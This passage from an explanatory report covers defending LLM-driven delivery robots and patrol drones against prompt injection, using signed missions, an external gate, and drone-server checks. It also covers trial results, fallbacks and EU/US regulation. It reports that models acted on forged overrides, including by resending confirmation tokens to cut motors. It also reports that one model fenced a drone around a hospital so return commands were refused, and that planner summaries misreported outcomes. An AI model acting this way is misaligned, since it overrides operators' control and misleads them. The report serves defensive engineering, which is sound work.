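Each log entry includes a digest of the previous entry, so changing an old entry makes the later ones inconsistent. Because someone could still replace the whole log, the gate regularly signs the latest digest or stores it elsewhere. An operator investigating a wrong delivery could then see which source had tried to change the destination.

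### A false change and a genuine one

Suppose that at 14:10 the package robot reads a notice that Room 101 has closed and parcels should go to Room 103. The planner proposes driving to Room 103. The gate rejects the action because Room 103 isn't a permitted place and the new destination came from the camera, even though the mission is active, unexpired, correctly signed and assigned to the right robot. The robot waits and asks the operator.

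If the operator confirms that the notice is true, they can issue version 2 of the mission with Room 103 as the destination, a new one-time number and a new signature. The gate marks version 1 as superseded and would now reject a delivery to Room 101. When the planner proposes the trip to Room 103 again, the gate approves it and the safety check examines the route.

For the patrol, suppose an unknown sender tells the drone at 21:00 that its work is over, and the planner proposes returning to the pad. Returning is a permitted action, so a gate that checked only the type of action would allow it. But the autopilot reports a battery charge of 61%, and the patrol runs until 22:00. Neither condition for returning is met, so the gate rejects the action and the drone continues its patrol. If the guard wants the drone back at 21:00, they sign a new version of the mission with that finishing time.

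A misled planner could still keep the drone hovering at Gate 1 for the five minutes the record allows. After that, the command check would reject further hovering, and conventional software would have to resume the saved route or call the guard.

### What the trials and proofs establish

In the 240 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the planners proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them. It also rejected all 11 attacks that Chepuri and Srivastava built by hand. These included reusing a completed mission, giving one robot's mission to another and bypassing a required approval. The gate accepted all seven legitimate actions used as controls.

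The 109 rejections are limited evidence that the design is secure. A trial counted only if the planner had changed a protected part of the mission, and the gate compares those parts with the record, so a correctly written gate should reject every such action, however persuasive the attack. The rejections show that the gate worked as designed with two very different planners. They are less informative about mistakes in the record or in the translation of an action, where the design is more likely to fail.

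Seven controls are also too few to show that the gate won't obstruct normal work. Even with no false rejections among them, the true false-rejection rate could be as high as 35%. Chepuri and Srivastava leave simulator tests and the paired tests they propose to future work.

Their main proof limits the chance of an attacker getting an unauthorised action through the gate:

chance of acceptance ≤ chance of forging a signature + chance of a hash collision

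A hash collision occurs when two different records have the same digest. With sound cryptography, both chances are negligible. However, the formula holds only if the gate's software has no errors and the attacker has neither the signing key nor control of the gate. The other guarantees have their own assumptions.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can run a finished mission again | The list of finished missions survives a restart | Staff restore an old backup, and yesterday's delivery becomes active |
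| A mission works on only one robot | The robot's identity comes from a trusted local source | The gate accepts a robot name that an attacker sent over the network |
| A notice can't change the destination | Software keeps the provenance labels accurate | A program copies camera text into a field marked "operator" |
| Changes to the log are detectable | A trusted copy of the latest digest exists elsewhere | An attacker replaces both the log and the digest |
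| Every movement is authorised and safe | Both checks are correct and know the robot's true state | The robot misjudges which room it is in |

The proofs also don't cover an authorised operator who signs a harmful mission. Requiring a supervisor's approval for unusual destinations would make this harder, though the operator and supervisor could collude.

### A missing battery condition

A gate can enforce its rules correctly and still allow the wrong action if the rules are missing a condition. Chepuri and Srivastava intended the robot to return to base only when a trusted reading showed that its battery was low, but they had left this condition out of the mission's rules. In an early test, Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed returning, and the gate allowed it. When they added the condition and replayed the same action, the gate rejected it, so the perfect rejection record applies to the corrected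 rules.

The same omission in the guard's record would let a false message end the patrol. Operators are likely to forget conditions if they write every mission from scratch, so a company would do better to keep a tested template for each kind of job. Before using a template, staff could test it against a set of known false changes, including an early return with a full battery.

### Limits on a drone's commands

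Ramos Silva and Burke added a different kind of gate to their drone server. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing tools to language-model programs and letting those programs call them. The standard doesn't determine whether a particular call is acceptable. They cite tests by another project, the Device Context Protocol, in which the standard's format checks rejected none of 138 attempts to exceed a model's permissions and only 1% of prompt injections.

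Their server therefore adds its own checks on the caller's identity and permissions, the request rate, the speed and altitude, the aircraft's state, and the geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. If a check malfunctions, the server blocks the command. Unlike AuthGuard-R, which limits what one mission may do, these checks set general limits on the aircraft. A drone that flew to Gate 3 instead of Gate 4 would stay inside the geofence and pass the server's checks.

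The server keeps its own geofence, separate from the autopilot's, because someone may have switched the autopilot's off. In 110 simulated trials, the researchers ordered language models to fly an aircraft 50 km away. The models declined in 48 trials, the server blocked the flight in the other 62, and no aircraft left the permitted area. On a real drone, the server rejected a target 30 metres outside the boundary.

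Altitude limits blocked every attempt to climb to 5,000 metres, but they are easy to get wrong. One program may measure height from sea level, another from the take-off point, and a third as a distance downwards. Five times in the project's code, confusing these conventions turned "20 m above home" into an order to fly underground.

A limit also offers little protection if the planner can change it. In one simulated trial, GLM-4.7-Flash flew the drone to a hospital it had looked up and set a geofence around the hospital. Every command to bring the drone home was then refused. An authorised person should set the boundary, and the planner should have no function for changing it.

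No command should be able to reach the autopilot without passing through the gate. Before the researchers secured their network, anyone on the internet could send commands directly to one of their simulated autopilots. They also found that container software, which packages programs to run separately, could leave network ports open even when the computer's firewall appeared to have closed them.

Such checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out. Across 80,551 calls, they took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the time a model's command usually takes to complete.

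The researchers also wrote 29 tests in which a hostile or confused client tried to misuse the server, using a simulated drone. The tests included forged tokens, targets outside the geofence, excessive requests and attempts to switch off protections. Six checked that earlier faults hadn't returned. All 29 produced the expected result, which in four cases was to allow the command, so that a server that blocked everything couldn't score perfectly. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that people who test their own gate can include only the attacks they think of.

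### Why a confirmation token is not human approval

The server requires a confirmation token, a single-use code that soon expires, for dangerous commands such as cutting the motors. When the model first sends such a command, the server replies with a token and a description of the consequences. The server carries out the command if the model sends it again with the token.

This prevents some accidents, because a model that calls the wrong function by mistake has a chance to stop. It also prevents an attacker from using an invented authorisation code. But the token arrives in a reply to the model, so a model that has accepted a false order can send the token back. In the simulated tests with a forged override, several models did this and cut the motors. One worked out the procedure from the function's description and the server's refusal.

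The exchange confirms only that the model asked twice. For human approval, the request has to go to a person through a channel that the model can't read or write to, such as an app on the guard's phone. The guard's approval should then reach the gate without passing through the model. Ramos Silva and Burke suggest a second step like this but haven't built it. In AuthGuard-R, approval requires a person's signing key, which the planner never receives.

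The app should show the gate's record of the change rather than the model's description of it. "Room 101 to Room 103, source: camera text" gives an operator a reason to be suspicious that "Updating the destination because of a closure" does not. The approval also has to apply to only one robot, one version of the mission and one action, so that permission to enter one restricted room doesn't open all the others.

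### What a strict gate costs

Vague missions become harder to run because the operator has to decide how much the record should allow. If it names only one corridor, a spilled drink may force the robot to stop and ask for a new route, but if it allows any corridor and any nurse station, an attacker has many authorised destinations to choose from. AuthGuard-R lets the operator list alternatives before signing, so the robot can switch from the main corridor to the east one without asking again, but the operator has to predict which alternatives the robot will need.

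In some emergencies, the people who need to direct a robot, such as a paramedic whose doorway it is blocking or a police officer outside a house, have no key to sign commands. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, going to a marked safe position or calling for help. A robot could then move aside for a paramedic without accepting a new destination. A stranger could also use these actions to delay the robot, but not to choose where the package goes.

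A robot that has lost radio contact can't receive a cancellation. If its signed mission stays valid all day, it may carry out an order that the hospital withdrew hours ago. A short expiry time limits this risk, but it may also stop a slow delivery just before the robot arrives.

When the gate fails, the robot stops ordinary work. Chepuri and Srivastava designed it this way because sending the planner's commands straight to the controller would remove the protection just when something had gone wrong. But an attacker who can crash or overload the gate can also stop the robot, and the proofs don't cover such attacks. Keeping the gate small makes it easier to test, and their prototype has about 1,800 lines of code.

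Even a correct rejection may end a mission, because some models don't recover well. Ramos Silva and Burke looked at ordinary simulated missions in which at least one command failed or was refused. The models still completed 46 of 67 such missions with ArduPilot and 39 of 74 with PX4, another open-source autopilot. With ArduPilot, four models recovered every time, while Grok 4.20 never did, with or without reasoning. Operators should therefore test how a planner responds to a refusal, as well as how often its commands need to be refused.

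### Where to wait when something goes wrong

A ground robot can usually stop, but it shouldn't stop in a fire exit or a lift. A drone has to choose between hovering, returning and landing before its battery runs out. The table lists a suggested fallback for each. The drone's battery limits and its response to old data come from Ramos Silva and Burke's server.

| Problem | Ground robot | Patrol drone |
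|---|---|---|
| The gate rejects an action | Continue on an approved route, or wait at the side and ask | Continue on the saved route, or hold briefly and ask |
| Sensor data are missing or out of date | Stop away from doors and stairs | Refuse take-off and new destinations, but still allow hovering, returning and landing |
| Radio contact is lost | Finish an approved trip if the mission is still in date, or go to a marked waiting place | Follow the autopilot's preset response, such as hovering or returning |
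| The battery is low | Go to the nearest approved charging place | Return at 25%, land at 10% |
| A collision is imminent | Brake | Avoid the obstacle using the autopilot |

Conventional software should start these responses, so that they still work if the language model fails. This also allows a stricter rule for the patrol, under which the planner can request an early return but not order one. The autopilot can still bring the drone home when its own instruments show a low battery, and the guard can order it home at any time.

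An intruder could still stop a patrol by jamming the radio if the drone were set to quit when it lost contact. Where it is safe and lawful, the drone could instead finish a saved route on its own. Ramos Silva and Burke tested part of this idea by shutting down the program supervising a simulated flight. The drone reached four more points on its route before another program took over. The server stayed connected to the aircraft throughout, so the test doesn't show what would happen during jamming.

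Whichever fallback the drone uses, the guard needs a message such as "Patrol stopped at 21:04, Gate 3 last filmed at 20:51". The message should be based on the drone's flight log because the planner's summary may be wrong, as it was in many of the failed missions.

### Remote operators and locked cargo

Most of these fallbacks end with a call to a human operator, and a company has a limited number of operators. Suppose each of 100 robots asks a question every two hours and each answer takes two minutes. That makes 50 questions and 100 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy two operators almost fully. If someone tapes up notices that double the number of questions, the company needs four operators. Operators who fall behind may start approving requests without reading them, and their approval would then give little more protection than a token the model can send back.

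Grouping similar requests would help. If 20 robots send requests about the same notice, one operator can ring the ward and settle the matter for all of them, though each robot's mission still needs its own signed change. Robots that aren't blocking anyone can wait while operators deal with a drone that is using up its battery.

The gate can also control a locked hold. The mission permits the robot to unlock it only once, in Room 101, after the recipient enters the right code. The code still protects the package if the robot mistakes Room 103 for Room 101, because the person in Room 103 wouldn't know the code.

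Staff need a way to open the hold if the robot breaks down with urgent medicine inside. A physical key kept on the ward would let them do this without giving the planner or a remote attacker another way to open it.

### What the law requires

Current rules mostly concern physical safety and product security rather than who may change a delivery address. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets health and safety requirements for designing and building machinery. As corrected in July 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lawmakers intended it to cover autonomous mobile machinery and AI that performs safety functions.

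The regulation is meant to protect people from harm. It would probably cover a delivery robot, but one that safely takes a parcel of books to the wrong room may still comply. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, a summary of the original proposal, lists exclusions for machinery designed for military or police use and for research machinery used temporarily in laboratories. The adopted regulation also excludes means of transport by air, so the patrol drone falls mainly under aviation law.

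The EU Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is more relevant to flaws like those at Aethon and Pudu. It requires makers of products with digital elements to control access and handle vulnerabilities. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers had to begin reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act excludes medical devices and vehicles covered by certain other EU rules, products with EU aviation safety certification, and products made solely for defence or national security. It may cover a small drone that has no EU aviation safety certification.

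The Act also requires products to protect commands from changes the user hasn't authorised. A regulator might apply this to a destination altered by prompt injection, but the Act doesn't specifically require signed missions or a gate outside the language model.

Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* explains that the existing US rule for small drones, Part 107, dates from 2016 and covers aircraft of up to 55 pounds. Operators currently need waivers or exemptions to fly beyond their own sight. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), the proposed Part 108 would replace these with general rules for low-altitude flights, including package delivery. It would not allow drones to carry people.

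The proposal, which the government published on 7 August 2025, would also place cybersecurity duties on the drone industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025). A later notice, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, reopened the comment period on right of way and on how aircraft signal their presence to each other. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that the final version will cover security and record-keeping, and that a transport official expected it to stay close to the proposal.

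*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final version of Part 108 was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. Until it takes effect, a company still needs a waiver or exemption to fly a patrol beyond its operator's sight. Neither Part 107 nor Part 108 applies to the package robot, because both are aviation rules.
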